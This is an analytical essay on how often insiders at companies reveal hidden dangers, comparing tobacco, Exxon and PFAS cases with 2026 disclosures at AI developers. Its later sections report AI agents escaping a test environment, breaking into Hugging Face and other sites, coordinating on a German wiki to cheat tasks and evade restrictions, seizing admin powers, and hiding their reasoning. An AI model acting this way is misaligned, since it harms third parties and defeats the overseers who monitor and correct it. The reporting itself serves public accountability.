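Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people at a developer see a failed test. Each of them who worries about AI has a 4 percent chance of telling an outsider, and each of the others has a 0.2 percent chance. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks depends heavily on who works there:

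| Pattern | Worried people among the 100 | Chance that at least one speaks |
|---|---|---|
| Staff resemble the wider profession | 30 | 74% |
| Worried people avoid the company | 5 | 33% |
| Worried people join in order to help | 60 | 92% |
| They join, then most leave and others replace them | 10 | 44% |

The test result and the law are the same in every row, and we can't use a fraud-reporting rate to choose between the rows. Some people might avoid working for a building firm with a bad reputation, but few become accountants there hoping to prevent a catastrophe.

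No public survey seems to have measured whether the staff of AI developers are more or less worried than similar people elsewhere. The thousand signatures show that many worried people still worked in the industry in July 2026. They don't show what share of the people who see test results are worried, because companies like Google and Meta employ large numbers of people who never work with a frontier model.

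The 92 percent may also be too high. Someone who joined to make AI safer has a good reason to keep her job, since she can't fix the next model if she's fired. She might push hard inside the company but refuse to talk to outsiders. If that cut each worried person's chance of speaking to outsiders from 4 percent to 1 percent, the chance that anyone did would fall to about 50 percent.

A wave of resignations could lead to more general warnings in the press but make it less likely that anyone reports the next failed test. A researcher who resigns no longer has to protect her job, and several who left OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 criticised how the companies handled AI. She can also reveal what she saw before she left, if she is willing to risk a lawsuit. But she won't see later test results, and her replacement may not find them worrying.

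## Lawful and disputed hazards that companies knew about

Fraud data contain no lawful cases, so forecasting how people treat lawful dangers requires a different reference class. The closest is probably legal products that did their harm slowly and whose dangers the public thought experts disputed, while the companies' own staff knew the dangers were real. Cigarettes, fossil fuels and the chemicals used to make non-stick pans all fit fairly well. Lawyers and journalists have also obtained many of the companies' internal documents, which show what people inside knew and when.

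### Tobacco

In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress that they believed nicotine was not addictive. The next month Stanton Glantz, a tobacco industry researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, received an unsolicited box. The return address was "Mr Butts", a cartoon character who talks children into smoking. According to PBS, the box held 4,000 pages of documents from Brown & Williamson, the third-largest American tobacco company, showing that the industry had known for thirty years that nicotine was addictive.

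The papers came from Merrell Williams, a paralegal whose story Cummings and Pollay tell in *Exposing Mr Butts' tricks of the trade* (2002). Brown & Williamson's law firm hired him in 1988 to read the company's files and pick out whatever might hurt the company in court. He kept copies of thousands of pages. After the firm laid him off, he developed a heart condition, blamed it on the stress of what he had read, and threatened to sue unless the firm settled with him, but the firm sued him for theft.

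Jeffrey Wigand, the company's former head of research, is much better known. He told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that executives thought of cigarettes as a way to deliver nicotine. CBS held back the interview in November 1995 because it feared a lawsuit, and broadcast it early the next year. By then the Journal of the American Medical Association had published a series of papers on the documents, beginning with *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995). Wigand was an important witness, but like Sherron Watkins at Enron, he wasn't the first to reveal the story.

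Outsiders had found the dangers without help from either man. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, and in 1988 that nicotine is addictive. Williams revealed that the companies had believed this too while denying it.

Tobacco companies therefore manufactured much of the public dispute. In January 1954 their advertisement in 448 newspapers questioned the research linking smoking to cancer and promised impartial studies. Some honest scientists still had doubts then, but the companies kept the dispute going for decades after most of those doubts had gone.

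No law required the companies to publish what they knew about nicotine, but in 2006 a federal judge ruled that the big tobacco companies had engaged in racketeering by deceiving the public. An employee in 1970 could hardly have predicted that ruling, and Williams ended up in court before the companies did.

His leak also helped other people's lawsuits. Cummings and Pollay write that the leak made further documents easier to obtain, and a settlement with Minnesota later released about 33 million pages.

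### Exxon's climate forecasts

In 1977 James Black, a scientist at the oil company Exxon, told its management committee that carbon dioxide from burning fuel could make the Earth hotter than it had been in at least 150,000 years. The company then ran its own climate research. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications and found 16 explicit temperature forecasts, in seven internal memos and five published papers. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the forecasts, usually with academics.

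The researchers tested the forecasts in two ways. The first test compared the predicted warming per decade with the recorded warming, and a forecast passed if the gap was within the margin of error. Ten of the 16 passed. A forecast with correct physics could still fail this test if people burned more or less fuel than expected, so the second test compared the warming for a given increase in the heat that the atmosphere traps. Twelve passed. Because some documents gave several scenarios, the researchers also counted each graph or table only once, and 10 of 12 passed the first test and 9 of 12 the second. Depending on the method, 63 to 83 percent of the forecasts were accurate.

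A vague forecast passes such tests more easily than a precise one, so Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, which compares a forecast's error with the error of predicting no change. Suppose a model predicted 0.25°C of warming in a decade and the planet warmed by 0.20°C. The model was off by 0.05°C and a prediction of no change was off by 0.20°C, so the model's skill is 1 − 0.05/0.20, or 75 percent. Exxon's forecasts averaged 67 percent, compared with 69 percent for 18 academic and government models.

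The company says this proves very little. Its spokesman told Scientific American that Exxon's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, and that its research had led to nearly 150 papers, more than 50 of which were peer-reviewed and public. This is a good answer to the charge that Exxon hid the science. The forecast with the highest score, 99 percent, was published openly in 1985.

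It is a poor answer to the charge that executives misled people. In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, dismissed climate projections as based on unproven models or "sheer speculation", and in 2013 his successor called the models "not competent", according to Fortune (2023). None of the company's own forecasts had allowed for the possibility that people would cause no warming. (Two of the three researchers have given expert input to some of the lawsuits over climate damage, but anyone can check their calculations against the graphs.)

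Exxon's scientists were less certain than they look in hindsight. In 1982 they had only a forecast, which proved right by 2019, and the company's models had a margin of error of about 21 percent. There was a real dispute about how much the planet would warm and how soon, but the dispute about whether people were warming it at all was largely manufactured, at least by the time Raymond spoke.

It isn't clear that Exxon broke any law. It won a 2019 trial in New York over whether it had misled people about climate change, as *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s* notes. In October 2026 the US Supreme Court heard arguments about a lawsuit by Boulder, Colorado, against Exxon and another oil company, Suncor. The ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar claims go ahead, according to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz,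 2026). So 49 years after Black's briefing, an Exxon employee still couldn't be sure whether there had been anything illegal to report.

Journalists exposed the gap between what Exxon knew and what it said. Inside Climate News' *How We Got the Exxon Story* describes how the investigation began when a staff member at the small news organisation pitched the idea to doubtful colleagues. Reporters collected the names of former employees and went looking for them. The 2015 series used dozens of interviews with former employees and others, along with internal memos that the Online News Association's *Exxon* says came from sources. Some insiders were evidently willing to talk once asked, but nobody knows how many would have talked twenty years earlier.

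### Forever chemicals at DuPont and 3M

PFAS are a family of synthetic chemicals that repel water and grease and hardly ever break down. DuPont used one of them, PFOA, to make Teflon. 3M also made PFOA, along with PFOS, a related chemical associated with its fabric protector Scotchgard.

*The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) analyzes 39 industry documents. In 1961 DuPont's chief of toxicology reported that chemicals of this type enlarged the livers of rats even at low doses. In a 1979 study, two dogs died after a single dose. By 1981 DuPont knew that two of eight babies born to exposed workers had eye defects, yet it told employees that it had no evidence the chemical caused birth defects. Eight births are too few to prove that the chemical caused the defects, and the documents come from a lawyer who was suing DuPont, so they probably show the company at its worst. But DuPont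 moved women away from the chemical, which suggests that someone there took the results seriously.

3M knew by the 1970s that PFOS was in the blood of ordinary people. Two academics had found a fluorochemical in human blood and asked whether Scotchgard was the source. A 3M scientist confirmed that the chemical was PFOS, but company lawyers urged his laboratory not to admit it, according to notes described by ProPublica (2024).

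About twenty years later a 3M chemist named Kris Hansen, who knew nothing of this, found PFOS in samples from dozens of blood banks. Her managers suspected her equipment. They bought expensive new machines and had her repeat the tests at the manufacturer's offices. She sometimes doubted her own work. After she presented her findings to the chief executive, her boss put another scientist in charge of the research and told Hansen not to ask questions about results.

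Hansen is probably the closest of these people to the researcher with the failed test. Colleagues who sounded reasonable kept telling her that her finding was a false alarm, and she didn't speak to a journalist until 2023. Jim Johnson, the boss who had given her the assignment, had found PFOS in blood himself in the 1970s. He knew she would find it and document it thoroughly, and he told ProPublica that "it was time."

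One employee did warn people outside the company. In March 1999 Richard Purdy, an environmental specialist at 3M, emailed his resignation to his managers and copied in two people at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In *Rich Purdy's resignation*, Purdy (1999) complained that 3M had told the agency it had found PFOS in the blood of animals, but not that these included eaglets too young to have eaten anything except fish from remote lakes. Finding PFOS in those eaglets meant the chemical had spread very far. He also put the probability of harm to sea mammals at "greater than 100%", which is impossible. He may have meant that exposure exceeded a safe level, but a sceptical manager could have used the mistake to dismiss the rest of his email.

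A letter from 3M (1999) shows that Purdy then changed his mind and stayed. He left in February 2000, and three months later the company announced that it would stop making most of its PFOS and PFOA products, according to Minnesota Public Radio (2005). His email may have contributed to that decision, but Hansen's blood tests may have too.

Unlike in the other two cases, the company had a clear duty to report what it knew. Making the chemicals was legal, but since 1977 the Toxic Substances Control Act has required companies to tell the EPA about substantial risks. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million, which EPA (2005) called the agency's largest civil administrative penalty, and to spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. The settlement was mostly over information DuPont hadn't reported, some of it from 1981. DuPont said it had read the rule differently and admitted no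 liability.

The DuPont documents came out through a lawsuit over dead cattle. The Tennants, a farming family near a DuPont plant in West Virginia, sued after losing hundreds of animals, and their lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained the company's papers. Mother Jones' *Coming Clean* (2001) reports that he wrote to the EPA in March 2001 asking it to stop production.

### Three long silences

| | Tobacco | Exxon | PFAS |
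|---|---|---|---|
| What did insiders know? | Nicotine is addictive | Burning fossil fuels would warm the planet, and roughly how fast | The chemicals harmed animals and were in people's blood |
| Was it unlawful to keep quiet? | No, but a court later ruled against the public denials | Apparently not, though lawsuits over public statements continue | Yes, from 1977, if the risk was substantial |
| Was the dispute real? | Mostly manufactured | Real about the amount of warming, largely manufactured about its cause | There was little public dispute, because the companies kept the evidence secret |
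| How did outsiders find out? | A paralegal, then lawsuits | Journalists, helped by former employees | A lawsuit (DuPont); an employee's email to a regulator, then a company announcement (3M) |
| Roughly how long did it take? | 30 years | 38 years | 40 years (DuPont), 25 years (3M) |

Internal reports were common in these companies. Exxon's scientists briefed executives repeatedly, and Purdy wrote that 3M's ecotoxicologists had been asking for a proper risk assessment for more than twenty years. External disclosures by employees were rare and late. This fits the earlier evidence that doubt about a hazard, or its legality, deters employees from warning the public more than from warning managers.

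The cases give less support to the idea that illegality determines whether insiders come forward. From 1977, DuPont's staff could cite a federal reporting rule, yet the company's secrets lasted at least as long as those of the tobacco companies, which were under no such rule. Perhaps few of DuPont's chemists had heard of the rule, but the company's legal duty did little to bring its employees forward.

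The three cases also aren't equally good evidence about insiders. If an Exxon scientist had taken the company's forecasts to a newspaper in 1985, readers would have learned roughly what university scientists were already publishing. There was little to leak until executives began contradicting those forecasts. The same is largely true of smoking and cancer after 1964. PFAS is the best test of whether employees will reveal a danger that outsiders don't know about, and almost no employees revealed it for decades.

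### What famous cases leave out

These cases are famous partly because the silence lasted so long, so they don't show that insiders nearly always keep quiet about lawful hazards. If a 3M chemist had called a newspaper in 1975 and the company had stopped making PFOS, the story might have received a short article and no attention from historians. The cases also exclude hazards that are still secret.

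Suppose there are 100 such hazards. Employees expose 40 within a year, ten come out as scandals after thirty years, and 50 never come out. Someone who studies only the scandals sees ten hazards that stayed secret for thirty years. She would see the same ten if employees had exposed none of the hazards early and the other 90 had never come out.

Collections of whistleblowers have the opposite problem, because they leave out insiders who kept quiet. Political scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable, meaning choosing cases by the outcome one wants to explain. Beri and Baker, who took their lists from Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers, acknowledge the problem. They tried to make up for it by noting what they could find about colleagues who had kept quiet, but that information was too patchy to publish.

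This limits what we can learn about AI from their figures. Their sample has seven frauds and six safety violations, but similar counts don't mean that people report the two equally often, because one may be much more common than the other. If workplaces have ten safety violations for every fraud, each violation is less than a tenth as likely to produce a famous whistleblower. The sample is also small. Finding six safety violations among 30 cases is consistent with a true share on such lists of anywhere from about 8 to 39 percent.

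Their finding that 20 to 33 percent of the whistleblowers were complicit has the same weakness. If 60 percent of silent witnesses were complicit, the finding would suggest that complicity keeps people quiet, but if 25 percent were, it would not.

Reporting speed is also misleading, because it can be measured only for people who eventually report. At least 67 percent of these whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the problem, but that figure would have left out Jim Johnson during the two decades when he said nothing in public. It is therefore weak evidence that warnings about AI would come early.

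Lists also favour people with good stories. Beri and Baker found that only 13 percent of their whistleblowers sought anonymity, and they think this is largely because famous cases tend to have a named hero. Wigand, a senior scientist who risked his career by speaking on television, is easier to admire than a paralegal who first asked his old law firm for a settlement.

The tobacco archive might allow a better estimate. A lawsuit that forces a company to hand over nearly all its papers exposes secrets whether or not anyone inside wanted to talk, somewhat as the collapse of Arthur Andersen did. A historian could list every hazard in the archive's 33 million pages and count how many of them an employee had taken to outsiders before the lawsuits exposed them. That would give a rough rate of warnings per lawful hazard. It would miss any hazard that nobody wrote down, though, and Purdy complained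 that 3M had told his team not to put their thoughts in writing.

### How these hazards differ from AI

Outsiders could study cigarettes and the climate, and two academics found 3M's chemical in a blood sample in the 1970s. Outsiders don't have that kind of access to an unreleased AI model, so if AI insiders stay silent, their silence could do more harm than that of Exxon's scientists did.

Time also matters more. Suppose a secret hazard has a 3 percent chance of coming out each year. Over thirty years the chance is about 60 percent (1 − 0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.60), so a historian might reasonably say that such secrets tend to come out. But a developer may replace a model within a year, and the chance of hearing about its dangers by then is only 3 percent. A danger that newer models share could still come out later, though perhaps only after it had done harm.

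California's SB 53 gives large developers a reporting duty similar to the one DuPont and 3M had. The eaglet case shows how such a duty can fail. 3M's report to the EPA was true but left out the most important fact, which the agency could hardly have learned without someone like Purdy. An AI developer could likewise send California an accurate but unhelpful summary of its risk assessments.

The most obvious difference is that people now argue about AI risk in the open. Tobacco companies spent decades denying that their product was dangerous, while the heads of AI companies have said that theirs might be catastrophic. An employee who gives the same warning as her chief executive is harder to dismiss. But a company can acknowledge a risk in general and still leave out the details. When 3M announced in 2000 that its chemical was in people's blood, it didn't mention that in one of its 1970s experiments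 a fairly low daily dose had killed a monkey within weeks.

Exxon in the early 1980s may be the closest match for an AI developer today. It employed good scientists, worked with universities and published research on the harm its product could do. According to the Online News Association, that openness lasted less than a decade before the company and others in its industry began funding groups that spread doubt. AI developers could change similarly if talking about risk starts to lose them customers or lead to stricter laws.

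## The record of insider warnings from AI developers

What we know about insiders at AI developers comes from open letters, resignation posts, lawsuits and the press, because historians can't yet read the developers' files as they can the tobacco companies'. These sources cover only what insiders said in public, not what they told a regulator in confidence or saw and never mentioned.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

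On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They warned of risks ranging from misinformation to human extinction, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, and complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from telling the public more. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism, let staff report anonymously, support open criticism, and not retaliate against people who share confidential information about risks.

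OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened that April. Google didn't respond to journalists.

The letter is a general warning that describes no particular model, test or incident. Even so, some people seem to have thought it risky to sign. Only one of the seven named signatories, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, still worked for either company, and all four signatories still at OpenAI stayed anonymous.

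The specific disclosure had come a month earlier from Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing, when he left OpenAI, to promise never to criticise it. The exit agreement he turned down would also have stopped him from mentioning that it existed. On 11 May he confirmed in a comment on LessWrong, an internet forum, that he hadn't signed, and added that the equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Six days later the news site Vox published an investigation into the agreements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said the company wouldn't take back anyone's vested equity.

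OpenAI seems to have used terms like these since 2017, and AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed them. If so, hundreds of people kept the secret, some of them for years, before one refused to. One in 500 is 0.2 percent. That is a poor estimate of how often insiders speak, because we know about this secret only because someone revealed it. But it does show how one contract can silence hundreds of people at once, which is the situation in which adding more witnesses hardly helps. (The secret was also about a contract. Nobody learned from it that a model was dangerous.)

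In July 2024 OpenAI insiders complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements illegally stopped staff from warning regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to stop them, according to Transformer's December 2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. The public doesn't know whether the commission acted on the complaint. Five senators wrote to Sam Altman about it, and in September William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, testified to the Senate that companies were racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced AI safe.

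Signing the letter didn't end the AI career of any named signatory whose job AIWI could trace. Nanda still leads a team at Google DeepMind, and Saunders and another signatory now work at Anthropic.

### The resignations of 2026

General warnings became much more common in 2026. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that some safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within a week in February. A public letter in July asked the US government to regulate AI, and nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies signed it, according to *'Gambling with our lives'*, a CNN story carried by KSL.

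On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a more senior researcher who still worked there, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone in the next decade at under 10 percent, and said Anthropic had no plan for AI that exceeds people's ability to control it. He soon added that, according to the company's own risk report, today's models are unlikely to gain that kind of power. Anthropic replied that it had always been open about the risks and that its safeguards were among the strongest in the industry.

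David Robinson's essay about leaving OpenAI appeared in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had written the safety reports for 12 launches in his three and a half years there, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He thought AI companies should copy nuclear power plants, which have enough layers of backup that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI said it was tightening security in its testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models.

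Robinson would have read many test results while writing 12 safety reports, but the failure he pointed to, OpenAI's inability to stop its AI from going rogue during testing, was already public. He may have known of nothing worse, or he may have known of something he couldn't disclose, because quitting doesn't free people from the confidentiality agreements they signed when they joined. Kokotajlo said he was still bound by his, even after turning down the exit agreement.

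General warnings can still be useful to officials. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 and accused it of deceptive claims about safety. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk that people will irreversibly lose control of AI in the very near term. Bonta used their opinion to argue that the danger is urgent, but he needs facts about what the company knew to show that it misled anyone.

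### What insiders have revealed

Some of those facts have come out through the courts. Devin Kim, one of the first people hired at xAI, sued the company in June 2026. According to *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a summary by the law firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik DeBlouw, Kim says he repeatedly warned xAI's leaders that its chatbot, Grok, lacked adequate safeguards against discrimination, misinformation and answers about weapons. He says the company fired him in September 2025, days before he was due to present his findings to its leaders. These are allegations, and xAI may have had another reason to fire him.

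Kim raised his warnings only internally while he worked at xAI. The public learned of them nine months after he lost his job, because he sued. If xAI had thanked him and fixed the problem, there would probably have been no lawsuit or public disclosure. A company may therefore have few external disclosures either because its staff are afraid to speak publicly or because it listens to their internal warnings.

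OpenAI's dismissal of a senior safety executive in January 2026 raises the same difficulty. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company fired her within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove the firing was retaliation, and that her former coworkers can draw their own conclusions.

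Most of the other specific disclosures of 2026 reached the public through journalists in November. Two OpenAI employees told The New York Times about their emails warning executives about monitoring. Five people described years of complaints to OpenAI's leaders about lax security. Then, on 24 November, Mills published the account of unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, which drew on more than two dozen sources. Several employees told her that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared the companies would put profits ahead of safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

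Mills had at least 24 sources, but the two OpenAI employees with emails gave the public more information that anyone could check, because an email has a date, a sender and a reply. A statement like "Many employees no longer believe the models can be released safely" is worth knowing, but a company can respond to it without confirming or denying any particular event.

A journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers writes in the Transformer article that they usually come to the press as a last resort, after raising their concerns internally more than once. The two OpenAI employees fit that description. But journalists rarely meet employees whose managers listened the first time, or who gave up after one attempt.

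### Incidents that outsiders found first

When a danger comes to light without an insider's help, we can ask whether anyone inside knew about it and kept quiet. Several dangers came to light this way in 2026.

In July, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a Fortune commentary by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), says that OpenAI disclosed the incident only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. This is consistent with OpenAI's own account, which, according to Bonta's complaint, is that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

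If OpenAI's account is true, it would be unfair to say that insiders kept quiet about the attack, because nobody at the company had noticed it. They could have revealed the weak monitoring, which at least two of them had complained about to executives months before. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had already got out. Employees would have had something to report only if they had noticed those signs and ignored them.

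A second incident is a better test. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents began using DseWiki, a German-language website for programmers, as a message board to share ways to cheat on tasks and get around the company's restrictions. They made more than 15,000 edits. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) reported on 4 September that two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, had found the site in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised AI agents.

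OpenAI officials had already known for weeks, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. The outside researchers connected the episode to OpenAI partly because they noticed that its employees had repeatedly visited the site afterward. The public first heard about it from two people who didn't work at the company.

Once the outside researchers had their report, four people with inside knowledge told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look into such activity more widely, and that others at the company, including legal advisers, had resisted. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. It also said that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so didn't belong in its report on the Hugging Face attack. A few days later the company admitted that its incident reporting had to improve, according to Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a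 German wiki* (2026).

The silence about the wiki lasted weeks, compared with decades at DuPont and 3M. Frauds in the ACFE's data typically run for a year before anyone detects them. If Von Arx and Byrd had been away in August, an insider might have told a journalist in October, and the incident would then count as a successful insider warning.

Koch writes more broadly that the world went on to learn of other attacks, including one on an Australian health website and others on sites belonging to US government agencies. It would be easy to conclude that outsiders found all of these too, but Koch says only that they found at least one that OpenAI had kept quiet, and the wiki is the clear case. Bonta's complaint credits the later discoveries to both OpenAI and third parties. (Koch founded AIWI, which supports insiders, so he has an interest in showing that the public can't rely on the companies.)

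Some AI incidents have witnesses outside the company. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Irreplaceable Education Fund and three others filed against five AI companies, lists two that a librarian or a police officer could notice: an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Bonta alleges another incident that nobody outside OpenAI could have noticed, in which the company's agents broke into its own internal systems and gained an administrator's powers over them.

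The table lists who first made each of these facts public, as far as anyone has reported.

| What came out | When | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | May 2024 | A former employee |
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 2026 | The victim |
| OpenAI's agents on the German wiki | September 2026 | Outside researchers |
| Unheeded emails about monitoring | November 2026 | Two employees |
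| Years of complaints about OpenAI's security | November 2026 | Five unnamed people |
| Unreleased models that sometimes hide their reasoning | November 2026 | More than two dozen unnamed sources |

In this table, outsiders first revealed both attacks on other people's computers, and people with inside knowledge first revealed all four things that happened inside a company. We should expect this if each group reveals what it can see. The share of dangers first revealed by insiders therefore depends a great deal on which dangers we count. Their share is four out of four for events inside companies only because we have no way to list the internal facts that nobody revealed.

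### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had fired the three safety researchers it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside group (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). The researchers were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said it fired them for a "breach of trust".

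The three researchers deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could access because of a technical error, and reported it within minutes, according to Koch.

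OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information it thinks the three researchers shared, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The dispute also makes it unclear whether a list of AI whistleblowers should include them. If OpenAI is right, up to three insiders passed non-public information to an outside group, which would be external disclosure, though not to the public. The researchers' account is that they did their jobs and disclosed nothing they shouldn't have, in which case none of them would belong on the list.

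Accountants talk to outside auditors all the time, and nobody would confuse that with reporting false invoices to the police. Safety researchers' conversations with outside evaluators are easier to mistake for leaks, and this problem may well grow. Koch points out that two days before the dismissals became public, OpenAI and other companies signed an agreement with the White House promising to work with outside auditors or evaluators. More outside evaluators will mean more conversations like Korbak's, and probably more arguments about whether they count as leaks.

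The three believe the dismissals frightened their former colleagues, but some people still talked, and the most detailed press disclosures of the year appeared the following month. Some of the sources may have spoken because the dismissals convinced them that raising concerns inside the company was no longer safe.

### Are specific disclosures rare?

People who follow AI often think insiders constantly warn about the technology in general but hardly ever reveal anything specific. By number of people, this is clearly right. Nearly 1,400 signed the July letter alone, while perhaps a few dozen made the specific disclosures described here.

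The difference mostly disappears if we count events. The general warnings described above came in five events: the two letters, the February resignations, Coxon's post with Hubinger's reply, and Robinson's essay. There were also five specific disclosures: the exit agreements, Kim's lawsuit, the resistance to a wider investigation, the emails about monitoring, and the complaints about security. Mills's article falls in between. Someone else would divide these up differently, and they are only the cases that got attention. AIWI's collection of anonymous sources includes 16 cases about AI safety from a single year, which suggests that a fuller list would be much longer.

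Events are the better unit for comparison with fraud because Dyck, Morse and Zingales credited each fraud to whoever first exposed it, regardless of how many other employees spoke afterwards.

None of the five specific disclosures, though, is like the researcher's failed test, where someone reveals, before a company uses a particular model, a result suggesting that it is dangerous. Four are about how a company treated its own staff or their warnings. Kim's lawsuit comes closest, but people had been using Grok for years by the time he filed it.

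Complaints about management come out more easily partly for practical reasons. An executive who dismisses an email leaves a clear record, which is far easier for a journalist to check than a disputed test result. The company can also more easily claim that a test result is a trade secret.

Timing makes the gap worse. Few people outside OpenAI had reason to ask how well it monitored its tests before the Hugging Face attack. The attack gave technology reporters a reason to ask, and employees' complaints from months or years earlier became news, much as Exxon's former scientists talked once reporters sought them out. So far, many of the most useful disclosures from AI developers have explained problems the public already knew about.

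### Dangers nobody has counted

To work out how often insiders warn, we would need to know how many danger signals there were and how many people saw each one. Neither number is public, and even officials have had trouble getting the companies' incident records.

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to his complaint, the company then refused to provide details of the full set of incidents, and answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint, which covers several companies, the press reported dozens of incidents under investigation, then hundreds, then thousands. The two complaints cover different companies and probably different kinds of event, so their figures don't contradict each other. But a warning rate based on 80 incidents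 could be dozens of times higher than one based on several thousand.

Neither total is quite what we need. Many of the incidents may have been trivial, and an insider who kept quiet about a trivial incident hasn't failed to warn anyone. The list would also omit skipped safeguards that happened to cause no trouble, and the researcher's failed test, since her model never got out of anything.

The number of witnesses is even less certain. At least a few OpenAI employees visited the German wiki. If five people at the company understood what they were looking at and none of them told an outsider, their silence is weak evidence of how willing staff are to talk. It would be much stronger evidence if 500 had understood.

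A survey could settle some of this by asking AI staff about danger signals, as the Merit Systems Protection Board asked federal employees about wrongdoing, but in enough detail to tell which respondents saw the same incident. Some companies might not welcome such a survey. Koch told Transformer that AIWI received a cease-and-desist letter when it campaigned for one AI company to publish how it handles whistleblowers.

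Companies could also publish their own figures. Koch has asked them to report how many people use their internal channels and what happens to the reports, but as of December 2025 OpenAI had not committed to doing so. In August 2024, Senator Chuck Grassley asked OpenAI how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities. That number would have been hard to interpret, because if staff had to ask permission, those who most needed to reach a regulator would have been the least likely to ask.

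Official counts will help only a little. Developers have to report serious incidents under both Californian and European rules, which *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises for the companies' staff. The EU's AI Office also opened its channel for insiders in November 2025. But California exempts employees' reports and companies' incident reports from its public records law, according to the California Legislature's digest of SB 53, so journalists can't use that law to obtain them. The exemption protects the people who report, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether an insider's report came before or after the company's.

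California's annual summaries, which start in 2027, will also leave out people who saw a danger signal and didn't report it. Forty reports, for example, could be many or very few, depending on how many danger signals there were.

### If AI warnings were rarer, equally common or more common

The table illustrates how AI insiders could warn the public more or less often than employees expose fraud. It gives three invented totals for the dangers that insiders could have exposed at AI developers in one year. In each case, insiders are the first to expose ten of them. The comparison rate for fraud is a rough estimate that employees are the first to expose one in 20 securities frauds.

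| Dangers that insiders knew about | Share they were first to expose | Compared with securities fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | Four times as common |
| 200 | 5% | Equally common |
| 2,000 | 0.5% | A tenth as common |

The newspapers would carry the same ten stories in every row, so those stories don't help us choose a row. General warnings don't help either, because a person can write one without having seen any danger signal.

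Incidents that come to light in other ways are more informative, because they weren't selected for having a whistleblower. The German wiki is the only clear example so far in which insiders knew and outsiders revealed it first. It counts against the idea that insiders nearly always speak up quickly, but it does little to distinguish between the rows of the table, because an insider's silence is likely in all of them (80 percent in the first row, 95 percent in the second and 99.5 percent in the third).

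A longer list would be much more informative, and OpenAI apparently has one in its records of about 80 losses of control. If a court made OpenAI hand over those records, someone could count how many of the incidents an insider was the first to make public, as a historian could with the hazards in the tobacco archive. At the three rates in the table, we would expect a count of about 16, about four, or probably zero. If the count were zero, it would be hard to believe that AI insiders warn as often as employees expose securities fraud, because a 5 percent rate would produce that result only about 2 percent of the time (0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 0.02).

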